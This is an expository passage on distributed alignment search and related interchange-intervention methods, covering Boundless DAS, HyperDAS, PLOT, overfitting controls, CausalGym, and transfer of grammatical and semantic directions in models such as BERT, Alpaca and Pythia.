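Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on two trained networks that solved their tasks perfectly. One was trained to classify whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both mismatched, a version of the four-shape task that researchers had earlier built a network by hand to solve. The other was a BERT model trained on inferences like the rose and flower examples, with noun relation and negation as the two variables. The table gives the best IIA for a hypothesis with both variables.

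| Region allowed for each variable | Matching objects, layer 1 | Inference, layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace learned by DAS | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best block of neighbouring units | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Units closest to the learned subspace | 0.73 | 0.51 |

Chance is about 0.5, so the unit-by-unit alignments in BERT scored barely above chance, while DAS found a perfect alignment. The comparison somewhat favours DAS, because the scores are the best of three training runs, measured on the training pairs, and the search over blocks of units in BERT tried only five starting points per layer. A complete search was infeasible, as the researchers estimated it would take about $10^{58}$ seconds.

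### What the researcher must supply

DAS replaces the search over units, but it still needs four things from the researcher:

- pairs of inputs with a label for each input's value of the variable, such as animate or inanimate;
- the expected output for every swap, which comes from the high-level model;
- a site;
- the number of dimensions, $k$.

The labels and expected outputs express the hypothesis, so the researcher must already have one. Researchers seldom know the site and $k$ in advance, so they usually try many combinations and train a new rotation for each. Three later methods automate parts of this search, but all of them still need the pairs and the expected outputs.

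#### Learning the number of dimensions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns $k$ together with the rotation. It numbers the rotated coordinates and gives each variable a block with two boundaries, $b_1$ and $b_2$. Coordinate $i$ takes a share $m_i$ of its value from the source and the rest from the base, where

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_1}{\beta}\right) \sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - i}{\beta}\right)$$

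and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With boundaries at 100 and 200 and $\beta = 50$, coordinate 150 takes 53% of its value from the source, and coordinate 250, outside the block, still takes 26%. Because the edges are this soft, gradient descent can move the boundaries. Training gradually lowers $\beta$ to 0.1, at which point the shares are almost exactly 1 inside the block and 0 outside. For the final test, the method rounds them to 1 or 0.

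In 2023 the researchers applied this to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford had trained to follow instructions. They asked it to say yes only if a price fell between two limits, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They then compared four high-level models, each of which would solve the task perfectly.

| Variables in the high-level model | Best IIA | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
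| Price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Price is above the lower limit; price is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of limits as one variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The results favour the idea that Alpaca checked the price against each limit. Successful variables took up 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions. Each alignment used 20,000 training examples and about an hour and a half on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The researchers repeated the training for seven layers and a range of word positions, and their full set of experiments took roughly two weeks on 16 A100s.

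Boundless DAS is still used. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses it to avoid searching manually over subspace sizes.

#### Searching over word positions

DAS experiments usually fix the word position by a rule, such as the last token of a name. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose the position. Its inputs are a description of the variable, such as "the country of a city", and the target model's activations on the base and the source. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token. For the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", it pairs "nna", the last token of "Vienna", with "Paris", and the swap makes the model output "France".

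The second network also adapts the subspace to the description. It starts from a learned set of 128 directions and reflects them across a plane that depends on the description. Reflection keeps the directions at right angles to each other, so one trained network can produce a different valid subspace for each attribute. The researchers still choose the layer and the number of dimensions.

The RAVEL score averages how often a swap changes the attribute it should change and how often it leaves the others unchanged. On Llama 3 8B, with a separate HyperDAS for each kind of entity, the average score was 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for a version of DAS that always used the last token of the name. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation, but it used less memory when it covered all 23 attributes at once (68 GB compared with 110 GB), because DAS trains a separate rotation for each attribute.

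The improvement is hard to interpret as better localization. HyperDAS tended to read from the last token of a city's name in the source but write to the second-last token in the base. If a single token position held the country, reading and writing should both work at that position. When Sun and colleagues required the method to treat base and source alike, its average fell to 76.9%, barely above the older method's.

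A flexible search can also succeed without finding the variable. If the second network received as input the attribute the base prompt asked about, it could select an effective position whenever the answer should change and make no swap otherwise. Sun and colleagues hid that part of the prompt from the network to block this shortcut.

#### Narrowing the search with optimal transport

Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, look for promising sites before training any rotation. For each variable, their method records how a swap in the high-level model changes the output across a set of pairs, as a list of numbers $u_i$. For each candidate site, it makes the swap in the network and records the changes in the same format, which gives $v_j$. If a site carries a variable, its $v_j$ should be similar to that variable's $u_i$.

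The matching uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing two collections at the lowest total cost. It finds weights $T_{ij}$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, \lVert u_i - v_j \rVert^2,$$

with a small extra term that makes the calculation fast. In the standard form, every variable and every site must receive a fixed total weight. That rule works badly when most sites are irrelevant. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers, it selected layer 6 for one variable, where no swap succeeded. Chang and colleagues then allowed sites to go unmatched, and the method selected layers 17 and 19, where 69% to 78% of swaps worked.

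PLOT can search in stages, first matching whole layers and then groups of directions within the best layer. The result can be used directly as an intervention or to choose which layer to train DAS on. The table compares these options on three tasks. The multiple-choice task comes from MIB, a benchmark of interpretability methods. The task's two variables are the position of the correct answer and the letter that labels it.

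| Task | Method | IIA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching objects | PLOT | 0.993 | 4 seconds |
| | DAS at every layer | 0.997 | 184 seconds |
| Binary addition | PLOT | 0.936 | 20 seconds |
| | DAS guided by PLOT | 0.991 | 15 seconds |
| | DAS at every time step | 0.991 | 55 seconds |
| Multiple choice (Gemma 2 2B) | PLOT | 0.861 | 68 minutes |
| | DAS guided by PLOT | 0.875 | 25 minutes |
| | DAS at every layer | 0.896 | 510 minutes |

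On the multiple-choice task, the full search trains 520 rotations, one for each combination of ten subspace sizes, 26 layers and two variables, while Guided DAS trains 20. Guided DAS is less accurate than the full search on the position of the answer (0.881 against 0.922) and almost the same on the letter.

Much of the time saved seems to come from searching whole layers first, since simpler ways of matching also did well. Chang and colleagues tried scoring each site directly by its IIA. In a version of PLOT that copied units instead of learned or computed directions, this reached an IIA of 0.853 in 24 minutes. Optimal transport reached 0.833 in 49 minutes with the default lists of effects and 0.862 in 41 minutes with another kind of list.

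### Overfitting

A subspace trained on examples may fit those examples but fail on others. A $k$-dimensional subspace of an $n$-dimensional activation has $k(n-k)$ adjustable parameters. In BERT's 768-dimensional activations, that is 767 for one direction and 131,072 for a 256-dimensional subspace, while Geiger, Wu and colleagues had between 10,000 and 24,000 training examples. When a task has only two possible answers, each example rules out few subspaces, so many different large subspaces can score highly.

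Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the matching task. DAS could not raise the IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because so many random directions were available that some happened to move the output as required.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with an untrained copy of LLaMA, the model that Alpaca is based on. Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. They also found a subspace that shifted the output towards "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". These alignments scored zero on new prompts.

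The alignments in the trained Alpaca passed the same kind of test. One alignment, trained on prices between $5.49 and $8.49, scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on prices between $2.51 and $5.51. Other alignments scored 0.83 both when the researchers put irrelevant sentences before the instructions and when they changed the answers to "True" and "False". These transfer results are better evidence than the original IIA, because we would not expect a subspace that merely fitted the training prompts to work on the others.

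Learning a subspace's size automatically does not guarantee that the subspace will work on new pairs. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit when Olmo 3 7B adds numbers. On 64 pairs held out from training, the swap produced the exact predicted answer 1.6% of the time in an early version of the model and 12.5% in the final one. These low rates could result from overfitting, a poorly chosen site, a carry stored in a nonlinear form, or a model that doesn't add the way the hypothesis assumes.

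### What the number of dimensions means

If copying a single direction works across varied pairs, one number at that site is enough to switch the model's behaviour, as we would expect for a two-way distinction such as animacy. Copying only one number also limits how much other information is transferred from the source, although that number may track something related. For instance, if most animate nouns in the training sentences were subjects, the direction might carry subjecthood.

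A failed one-dimensional swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the distinction may need more than one dimension. For example, three equally distant categories form a triangle, which needs two dimensions. If the categories lie along a curve, copying a flat subspace may fail unless it covers the full activation.

A successful swap of many dimensions shows that those dimensions are enough, but not that the model needs them all. Alpaca's variables had only two values each, yet Boundless DAS gave them between 200 and 400 dimensions. The number also depends on the method. In the binary addition network, PLOT located the three carries in 1, 2 and 1 dimensions, while DAS used 2, 8 and 4 at the same time steps. DAS was more accurate, so some of its extra dimensions may have been useful, but neither set of numbers directly measures how many dimensions the network uses to represent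 a carry.

Larger subspaces also carry more unrelated information. In RAVEL, increasing the subspace from about 1% to 50% of the available dimensions generally made swaps better at changing the intended attribute but worse at leaving the others alone. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in Llama 3.1 70B. Larger subspaces had stronger effects, but the largest, with 2,048 dimensions, appeared to include information that varied with the context. That study also compared each subspace with random ones of the same size. This control is useful because copying enough random directions will eventually copy the variable too. A researcher who tests several sizes can report the smallest one that works and what else it changes.

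A large subspace may also contain something more specific than the variable it seems to carry. Geiger, Wu and colleagues checked for this by learning a second rotation inside the subspace that DAS had found. In the matching task, no part of the subspace for "the first two objects match" carried the identity of the first object (IIA 0.51, which is chance). In the inference task, half of the 256-dimensional subspace for the noun relation carried the identity of a noun (IIA 0.98). The researchers concluded that the subspace held the two words rather than the relation between them. The swaps had succeeded perfectly, but this was not evidence that BERT represented the relation itself at that site, because copying "dog" and "animal" together also copies the fact that one is narrower than the other.

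## Telling an abstract category from particular words: evidence from grammar

BERT's subspace for the noun relation turned out to hold the two nouns, and the same can happen with any subspace trained on a few sentence patterns. Suppose the training pairs are like "The author near the senators", which takes "is", and "The authors near the senators", which takes "are". If swaps along the learned direction change the verb, the direction may carry the subject's grammatical number. It may also carry something about the particular nouns, or just make "are" more likely in any sentence. New pairs from the same pattern might not separate these possibilities.

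Researchers have studied this problem mostly with grammar, because a grammatical category such as number appears in many constructions and languages and often determines the next word.

### Transfer tests and controls

In a transfer test, the researcher trains a direction on one set of sentences and then uses it, without further training, on sentences that share the category but differ in some other way.

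| What changes | Example for number | What a success counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The words in the sentence | Train on "author", test on "guard" | The direction carries particular nouns |
| The answer words | Train on "is" and "are", test on "has" and "have" | The direction only promotes "are" |
| The construction | Test on "The guards that hated the manager" | The direction depends on one sentence pattern |
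| The language | Test on Italian "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola" (the men near the table), which calls for "sono" | The direction depends on English words |

Controls check whether a method also succeeds when it should fail. A common one replaces the answer words with arbitrary words, so that singular subjects go with "dog" and plural subjects with "give". Researchers either train a new direction on the arbitrary answers, which measures how well the method can do when the model has no such rule, or keep the direction trained on "is" and "are", which tests whether it also affects unrelated words. Another control applies the direction to a different grammatical phenomenon, where it should have no effect.

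Researchers can also change the labels. Flipped labels pair plural subjects with "is", so if a method succeeds on them, it can impose a rule the model doesn't follow. Random labels remove the category from the data but keep the sentences. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used random labels to check a search for units that respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They selected the top 1% of units separately from two halves of the data. Averaged over seven models, the two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units across 67 English phenomena. When they used only grammatical sentences and arbitrarily labelled half of them ungrammatical, the overlap fell to 1%.

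### CausalGym and the odds score

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) built a benchmark to compare methods for finding directions that affect grammar. It has 29 English tasks, 28 of them adapted from SyntaxGym, an earlier set of grammar tests. Each task consists of pairs of grammatical sentence openings that differ in one feature and call for different next words. They tested Pythia models of nine sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. For each task, they used 400 examples to find a direction and 100 others to test it.

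They measured success with a log odds ratio, here called the *odds score*. Let $y_b$ be the word that the base calls for and $y_s$ the word that the source calls for. If $p$ gives the model's probabilities before the swap and $p'$ gives them afterwards,

$$\mathrm{Odds} = \log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p'(y_s \mid b, s)}{p'(y_b \mid b, s)}\right).$$

Suppose the base is "The author near the senators" and the model gives "is" a probability of 0.40 and "are" 0.05. After a swap from "The authors near the senators", it gives "is" 0.10 and "are" 0.30. The ratio of "is" to "are" before the swap is 8, and the ratio of "are" to "is" after it is 3, so the score is log 24, or about 3.2. A swap with no effect would score log 1, or zero.

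The odds score measures how far the swap shifts the odds between the two words, whereas IIA measures whether the answer changes. If the swap had left "is" at 0.20 and "are" at 0.10, the score would have been log 4, or about 1.4, although "is" would still have been more likely. The score also ignores every other word, so probabilities of 0.001 for "is" and 0.003 for "are" would again give 3.2, even though both words would be very unlikely.

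Arora and colleagues compared seven methods of choosing a single direction. For each method, they took the result at the best word position in each layer and averaged over the layers. The table shows the results for the largest model, averaged over all tasks.

| Method | How it chooses the direction | Odds score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Trains it to produce the source's answer | 9.95 | 2.48 |
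| Linear probe | Trains a classifier to separate the two labels | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts one label's average activation from the other's | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | Splits the activations into two clusters without labels and joins their centres | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Principal component analysis | Finds the direction of greatest variation, without labels | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Adjusts the difference in means for variation within each label | 0.27 | 0.34 |
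| Random | Draws it at random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The scale is logarithmic, so a score of 9.95 means the swap multiplied the odds in favour of the source's word by about 21,000, and the probe's score of 3.42 means a factor of about 31.

DAS has an advantage over the other methods because only it uses the model's output to choose its direction. To measure that advantage, Arora and colleagues repeated the tasks with "dog" and "give" as the answers. They subtracted the odds score on these arbitrary answers from the score on the real ones and called the difference selectivity, after Hewitt and Liang's measure for probes. DAS was more selective than the probe only in the three smallest models. In the largest, it was less selective than both the probe and the difference in means. Much of its lead therefore came from its ability to produce whatever answers it was trained on.

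In one task, the smallest model had to choose between "ever" and "never" after openings such as "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has". It was right only 38% of the time, but DAS still scored 5.50, while copying the source's whole activation scored 0.10. If the model had stored the distinction at one of these sites, copying everything there should usually have shifted the answer. DAS probably created an effect that was not part of the model's own computation.

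### Transfer between constructions

In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. In "I know that the man liked", the verb still needs an object, such as "him". Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty object position after "liked" the gap. Many theories treat filler-gap dependencies as one phenomenon that appears in questions, relative clauses and other constructions.

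To find out whether language models do the same, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied seven constructions:

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Question under "know" | I know who the man liked [.] | I know that the man liked [him] |
| Question under "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked [.] | I wonder if the man liked [him] |
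| Main-clause question | Who did the man like [?] | Did the man like [him] |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked [was] | The boy and the man liked [him] |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked [.] | It was clear that the man liked [the boy] |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked [was] | That the man liked [it] |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked [.] | Actually, the man liked [the boy] |

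They used one-dimensional DAS at every layer and at each word position from the filler onwards, in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. First they trained each direction on all but one of the constructions and tested it on the one left out. At every position in single-clause sentences, transfer to the left-out construction was significantly stronger than transfer to either of two controls.

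One control was subject-verb agreement. The other used intransitive verbs such as "ran" and transitive verbs such as "liked", because these are also followed by a full stop and "him" respectively. This second control tests whether the direction merely promotes a full stop, but only at the verb. At earlier positions, the control sentences differ in irrelevant words such as "some" and "that", so we would expect a swap there to have little effect either way.

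#### Sources and sinks

Boguraev and colleagues then trained directions on one construction at a time and tested each on all the others. This gives a transfer matrix, with a row for each training construction and a column for each test construction. They treated the matrix as a network with an arrow wherever transfer exceeded a threshold, and counted the arrows leaving and entering each construction over a range of thresholds. A construction with many outgoing arrows is a *source* of transfer, and one with many incoming arrows is a *sink*. (This is a different use of "source" from the source of a swap.)

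The researchers expected common constructions to be sources and rare ones to be sinks, since a model sees enough examples of a common construction to learn it well. In a sample of 16,622 English sentences, they counted 308 embedded questions but only 6 pseudo-clefts. Embedded questions tended to act as sources, and pseudo-clefts were a strong sink. But relative clauses, the most common construction with 504 examples, transferred poorly to the others, and topicalization, with 6 examples, received little transfer. The researchers point out that these two constructions share few grammatical properties with the rest. This explanation is plausible, and shared properties were associated with better transfer in their regression, but seven constructions are too few to separate the effects of frequency and similarity with much confidence.

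#### Limits on sharing

Directions trained on sentences about people ("who the man liked") worked less well on sentences about things ("what the man built"), even within one construction. This also counts against a single general filler-gap direction. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the regression implies an average odds score at the verb of about 11.2 when the training and test sentences agreed in animacy and 6.9 when they did not. Whether the training set included the test construction made no significant difference at the verb. Changing the animacy usually changed the question word and the pronoun as well, so the direction may partly depend on those words.

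Transfer between single-clause sentences and longer ones such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked" was also weak in places. It was above the controls up to "nurse", while the two kinds of sentence still look alike, then dropped at "said" and recovered gradually towards the final verb.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, asked which components move the information. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel and copy different information between positions. Kumon and Yanaka swapped the output of one head at a time, without learning any direction, on the same seven constructions with a wider vocabulary. In Pythia 1B, two heads in layer 7 and one in layer 9 (counting from zero) had the largest effects across the constructions. The same heads stood out in 20 naturally occurring sentences, and Gemma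 3 models also shared heads across constructions.

They found no such common set of components for words like "any", which need a suitable context such as negation or a question. A sentence can begin "No student has liked any" but not "The student has liked any". The components with the largest effects varied across eight such contexts, including conditionals and superlatives. Linguists have tried to explain these contexts with a single semantic property, but this result provides no evidence that the model computes one.

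Kumon and Yanaka also found that the shared filler-gap heads affect other constructions. When they multiplied the output of the three heads by up to 1.5, Pythia 1B generally got better at BLiMP's filler-gap tests, including tests with kinds of gap that had not been used to find the heads. It also improved on reflexives, quantifiers, "any", and agreement across intervening phrases, so the heads may handle long-distance relations in general.

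They also compared DAS with swapping whole components. They trained DAS on one vocabulary and set of templates and tested it on sentences with entirely different words and a new template. The DAS directions failed to generalise, while swapping whole components gave similar results on both sets. This raises a harder problem for the earlier transfer results, because Boguraev and colleagues' constructions had many words in common, and some of the transfer may have depended on those words. The head-level evidence doesn't have this weakness, but it is less specific about content, because two constructions can use the same head to move different information.

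### Transfer between languages

Switching to a different language changes nearly all the words at once. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* trained one-dimensional DAS in one language and tested it in others. The study covered fifteen languages, including English, Russian, Farsi, Korean and Chinese, and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. Not every language has every category, so the study tested number agreement in twelve languages, the gender of pronouns in thirteen and filler-gap dependencies in seven.

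Transfer to other languages was significantly above both controls for all three phenomena and all four models. One control kept the trained direction but replaced the answers with arbitrary words (translations of "dog" and "give"), and the other applied the direction to a different phenomenon. Results for new grammatical answers were more mixed. For number, directions trained on "is" and "are" also worked on "has" and "have" and their equivalents, significantly better than on the controls. For filler-gap dependencies, transfer to new answers was usually not significantly better than transfer to the arbitrary words. The researchers suggest that seven languages may be too few to detect the difference, but so far the evidence that a direction represents more than its answer words is stronger for number.

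#### Distance and family

The researchers also used a database of grammatical features to measure the syntactic distance between each pair of languages. Greater distance predicted weaker transfer for every phenomenon at every position they tested. An increase of one standard deviation in distance lowered the odds score by 0.32 to 1.04, depending on the phenomenon and position.

Language families explained much less. To see whether related languages behaved alike, the researchers mapped the languages by their patterns of transfer and computed a silhouette score, which is near 1 if each family forms a tight, separate cluster and near 0 if the families overlap. Most scores were between −0.2 and 0.3. Transfer within a family was significantly stronger than transfer to all other languages only at some positions in some models, and never for filler-gap dependencies.

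Syntactic distance may also be a proxy for shared vocabulary, since languages with similar grammar tend to share cognates and pieces of words, and all these measures were correlated in the sample. But transfer between languages with different scripts was still above the controls, so shared pieces of words cannot fully explain the transfer.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, shows how the probes themselves can cause measured transfer to fall with the distance between languages. He trained probes for grammatical agreement in seventeen languages with XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model. The probes transferred less well between more distant languages (a correlation of −0.66). But they also worked less well in their own language if it was unlike the others, and in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic they were no better than chance. A probe that doesn't work in Hindi will fail to transfer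 from Hindi, whether or not the model's representation of agreement is shared across languages.

Rahbar also added each language's direction to the model's activations while it read another language. This strengthened the model's preference for grammatical sentences more than adding random directions did. The effect seemed to weaken with distance between the languages when he counted all 272 ordered pairs as independent (p = 0.0006), but not when he used the seventeen languages as the units of analysis (p = 0.155). The fifteen-language study is less affected by these problems, because its regression gives each language its own baseline and its models did well on nearly all the test sentences. Its result is better evidence for a distance effect, but it needs replication with a wider range of languages.

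### How the mechanisms form in training

Studies of partly trained models suggest that when several constructions share a mechanism, a model learns to use it for them gradually rather than all at once. Kumon and Yanaka found that the effects for embedded questions in Pythia 1B were close to their final size by training step 4,000, out of 143,000. The effects for pseudo-clefts, which are rarer, were still below their final size at step 10,000, although both constructions ended up using the same heads.

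Arora and colleagues followed two other tasks through the training of the same model, Pythia 1B, and saw new stages appear abruptly. In the task with "any" after a negated subject, information at first went almost directly from "No" to the end of the sentence. By step 2,000 it went through the auxiliary verb on the way, and by step 3,000 it also went through the word "that". DAS also found some effect before training began, so its scores at early steps are not good evidence of a mechanism.

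Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, studied a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture that had learned from about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by the age of 12. They trained DAS on questions or on topicalization and tested it on both. The odds score for questions rose from about 0.8 after one million tokens to 3 after ten million and 10.6 after a hundred million. The final scores were:

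| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Transfer between the constructions was substantial but weaker than success within either one. It was stronger from the rare construction to the common one than in the other direction, although Desai and Nair had predicted the opposite from frequency. This difference disappeared with longer training, so which constructions act as sources may depend on how much training a model has had. Transfer was again better when animacy matched. Desai and Nair conclude that the model's representations are partly specific to constructions and to words.

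A child hears about ten million words between the ages of 2 and 5, and children show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies at around 18 months. The model therefore needed far more language than a child does to develop a strong effect.

### What successful transfer supports

When a direction learned from questions also works on clefts, differences along that direction probably affect the tested answers in the same way in both constructions. This is evidence that the direction plays the same causal role in both, and the evidence is stronger if the words and answers change too and the control scores stay low. It does not show that the rest of the computation is the same. Failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the model might use separate mechanisms for the two constructions, or DAS might have fitted the words of its training sentences.

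Transfer also doesn't show that the shared category is the one linguists use. In all seven filler-gap constructions, the missing phrase is the direct object of a verb, so a direction that encoded "this verb doesn't need another object" could pass every transfer test among them. The linguists' category also covers missing subjects and missing objects of prepositions, and it comes with rules about where a gap may not appear. Testing a direction on those cases would show whether the model's category is as broad.

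Kryvosheieva and colleagues' search for units gives some idea of how often the two kinds of category match. BLiMP sorts its 67 phenomena into 12 groups on theoretical grounds. Phenomena in the agreement groups shared many units. Tests of subject-verb agreement shared 40% of their selected units on average, and different types of agreement shared more units with each other than with other phenomena. But the phenomena grouped under quantifiers shared few units, as did those under irregular forms, although each phenomenon had its own consistent set. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the drop ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another. The shared units are therefore better evidence of a working category in some models than in others.

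A contrast between two values can also miss other values in the same category. English nouns are singular or plural, but Arabic also has a dual form for exactly two things. A direction trained on English "is" and "are" might change Arabic verbs from singular to plural without showing how the model represents the dual. To study the dual, a researcher would have to know that it exists and write sentences that use it.

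## Distinctions of meaning that have been located

The first interchange interventions, in 2020, concerned a distinction of meaning. Geiger, Richardson and Potts tested whether BERT had learned that negation reverses inferences like the one from "rose" to "flower". Such inferences are hard to test through next-word prediction. A singular subject makes "is" a likely next word, but the fact that a rose is a flower doesn't make any particular word likely. Natural language inference avoids this problem because the model outputs a label for a pair of sentences.

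### Negation and word meaning in BERT

The researchers built their dataset, MoNLI, from sentences in SNLI, an older inference dataset. They used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to replace one noun in each sentence with a broader or narrower one. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" became "The three children are not holding flowers". This pair gave a valid inference from the first sentence to the second and an invalid one in the other direction. In 1,202 of the 2,678 inferences, the noun was in the scope of "not".

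After training on SNLI alone, BERT labelled 94.4% of the inferences without "not" correctly, but only 2.2% of those with it. It was answering as if "not" were absent. Only 38 SNLI examples have negation in both sentences, so training on SNLI does little to discourage this. After further training on some of the negated inferences, BERT correctly labelled 90.0% of others with different nouns, so it had learned more than a list of noun pairs.

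The researchers searched this retrained network for the noun relation at 36 sites: each of BERT's 12 layers at the noun in the first sentence, the noun in the second, and a special token at the start of the input. Probes recovered the relation well at 34 of these sites, so probing hardly narrowed the search. Based on trial swaps, the researchers chose the second noun at layer 3 and ran all 7 million possible swaps there.

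They then looked for sets of inferences in which every swap between two members gave the predicted answer, and found sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such sets with more than 20 members would have been below $10^{-8}$. The phrase "partially embed" in the paper's title means that the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every swap within each set, with no claim about the other inputs.

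The largest set is less than 4% of the data and uses only 13 of the 69 narrower nouns. The researchers point out that this could understate what BERT had learned, because they tested only one site fully, BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs, and their search method could have missed larger sets. But with so few nouns, the result could also be explained by the nouns themselves. In the later DAS experiments on this task, the subspace found held the two words, which supports this explanation.

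### Sentences with several quantifiers

In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues studied sentences with more structure. Each sentence in their dataset, MQNLI, has two quantifiers chosen from "every", "not every", "some" and "no", and may also have adjectives, an adverb and a negation. For example, "Every baker eats no bread" contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread" if there is at least one angry baker.

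The high-level model is a tree that compares two such sentences piece by piece. It computes the relation between the two object nouns, combines this with the adjectives to relate the two noun phrases, and continues up the tree until it labels the whole pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

BERT reached 88.5% on the hardest version of the test, while a BiLSTM, an older kind of network, reached 46.3%. BERT's training included labelled pairs of phrases as well as whole sentences, and without the phrase pairs its accuracy fell to 54.5%. The researchers had therefore taught BERT many of the intermediate relations directly, but not where to store them or whether to use them for whole sentences.

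The researchers tested one node of the tree at a time. The sites they tested for each node were the activations, in 11 layers, at the words the node covers and at BERT's special tokens. In the inference from "Every baker eats some sweet bread" to "Every baker eats some bread", for example, the object phrase goes from narrower to broader. If a site carries that relation, replacing its activation with one from an example that goes from broader to narrower should change the answer from "entailment" to "neutral". For each site, the researchers ran a million swaps among 1,000 examples and measured the largest set of examples in which every swap worked.

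For almost every node, this set was much larger in BERT than in the BiLSTM. The best site for the object phrase was at layer 4, above the adjective in the first sentence. Probes could recover the same relation at nearly every site tested, while swaps worked at only a few, so here swaps were far more informative about location. But each test involved a single node, so the results don't show that the relation BERT computes for one phrase feeds into the relation for the next, as it does in the tree.

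### Negation in a model not trained for the task

Both these studies used networks that the researchers had trained on the task. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) applied DAS to two general-purpose models, Qwen3 8B and Phi-4 Mini, without training them further. The prompt gives one or more assumptions, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model answers that the claim must be true, that it must be false, or that its truth cannot be determined.

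The high-level model has a variable $m$, which is 1 if an assumption and the claim describe the same event and 0 if they don't. A second variable, $\rho$, is +1 if the assumption and the claim are both affirmative or both negative, and −1 otherwise. The claim is true if the product $m\rho$ is +1, false if it is −1 and unknown if it is 0. In the example, the assumption and the claim describe the same event, but only one of them is affirmative, so the claim is false.

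Doan and colleagues tested each variable with several kinds of swap, chosen to rule out different alternatives, and reported the lowest IIA among them, not the average. At the last token of the claim, the best layers gave these scores:

| Variable | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption is affirmative or negative | 68.3% | 70.2% |
| Claim is affirmative or negative | 77.0% | 88.1% |
| Events match ($m$) | 88.4% | 90.7% |
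| Polarities agree ($\rho$) | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The highest score is the hardest to interpret. When the events match, the answer is "true" exactly when the polarities agree, so a subspace that carried the finished answer would score as well as one that carried polarity agreement. Cases where the events don't match can separate the two, because the answer is then "unknown" whatever the polarities are.

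Doan and colleagues copied the subspace for $\rho$, the relation between polarities, from examples whose events didn't match into examples whose events did. When both examples had the same value of $\rho$, the answer should have stayed the same, but it changed in 86.5% to 99.9% of cases. The subspace therefore does not represent this relation independently of whether the events match. The models may not compute the relation when they don't need it.

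There is better evidence that the two variables work together. Starting from base inputs whose events didn't match, the researchers copied in one subspace, the other, or both. Copying both produced the intended "true" or "false" in 63% to 99% of cases, while copying only one did so in at most 12.5%.

The subspace for $\rho$, which DAS had learned only from "did not", also worked for "never", "it is not the case that" and "failed to", with an IIA of at least 98.3%. "Failed to" contains no negative word, so the subspace does not depend on one. On 620 natural examples from MNLI, swaps that should have reversed the model's preference between "true" and "false" did so 85% to 91% of the time, and swaps that should have left it unchanged did so 84% to 95% of the time. The hypothesis doesn't cover every kind of negation. For example, "No one visited PlaceA" rules out "John visited PlaceA", but the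 high-level model represents these as different events and outputs "unknown".

### Why meaning is harder to locate than agreement

Subject-verb agreement suits interchange experiments well because English subjects are singular or plural, the verb shows which, and the rule is the same whatever the sentence is about. Distinctions of meaning often lack these advantages.

Many distinctions of meaning are not marked by any single word. Asking the model for a label, as the inference studies did, supplies such a word, but a site may then encode the label instead of the meaning behind it. The experiments by Doan and colleagues had this problem even with careful controls.

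Differences in meaning can also be a matter of degree. An inference is either valid or not, at least in datasets like MoNLI, but a noun can be more or less animate and a phrase more or less metaphorical. A high-level variable with only two values gives no prediction for the cases in between.

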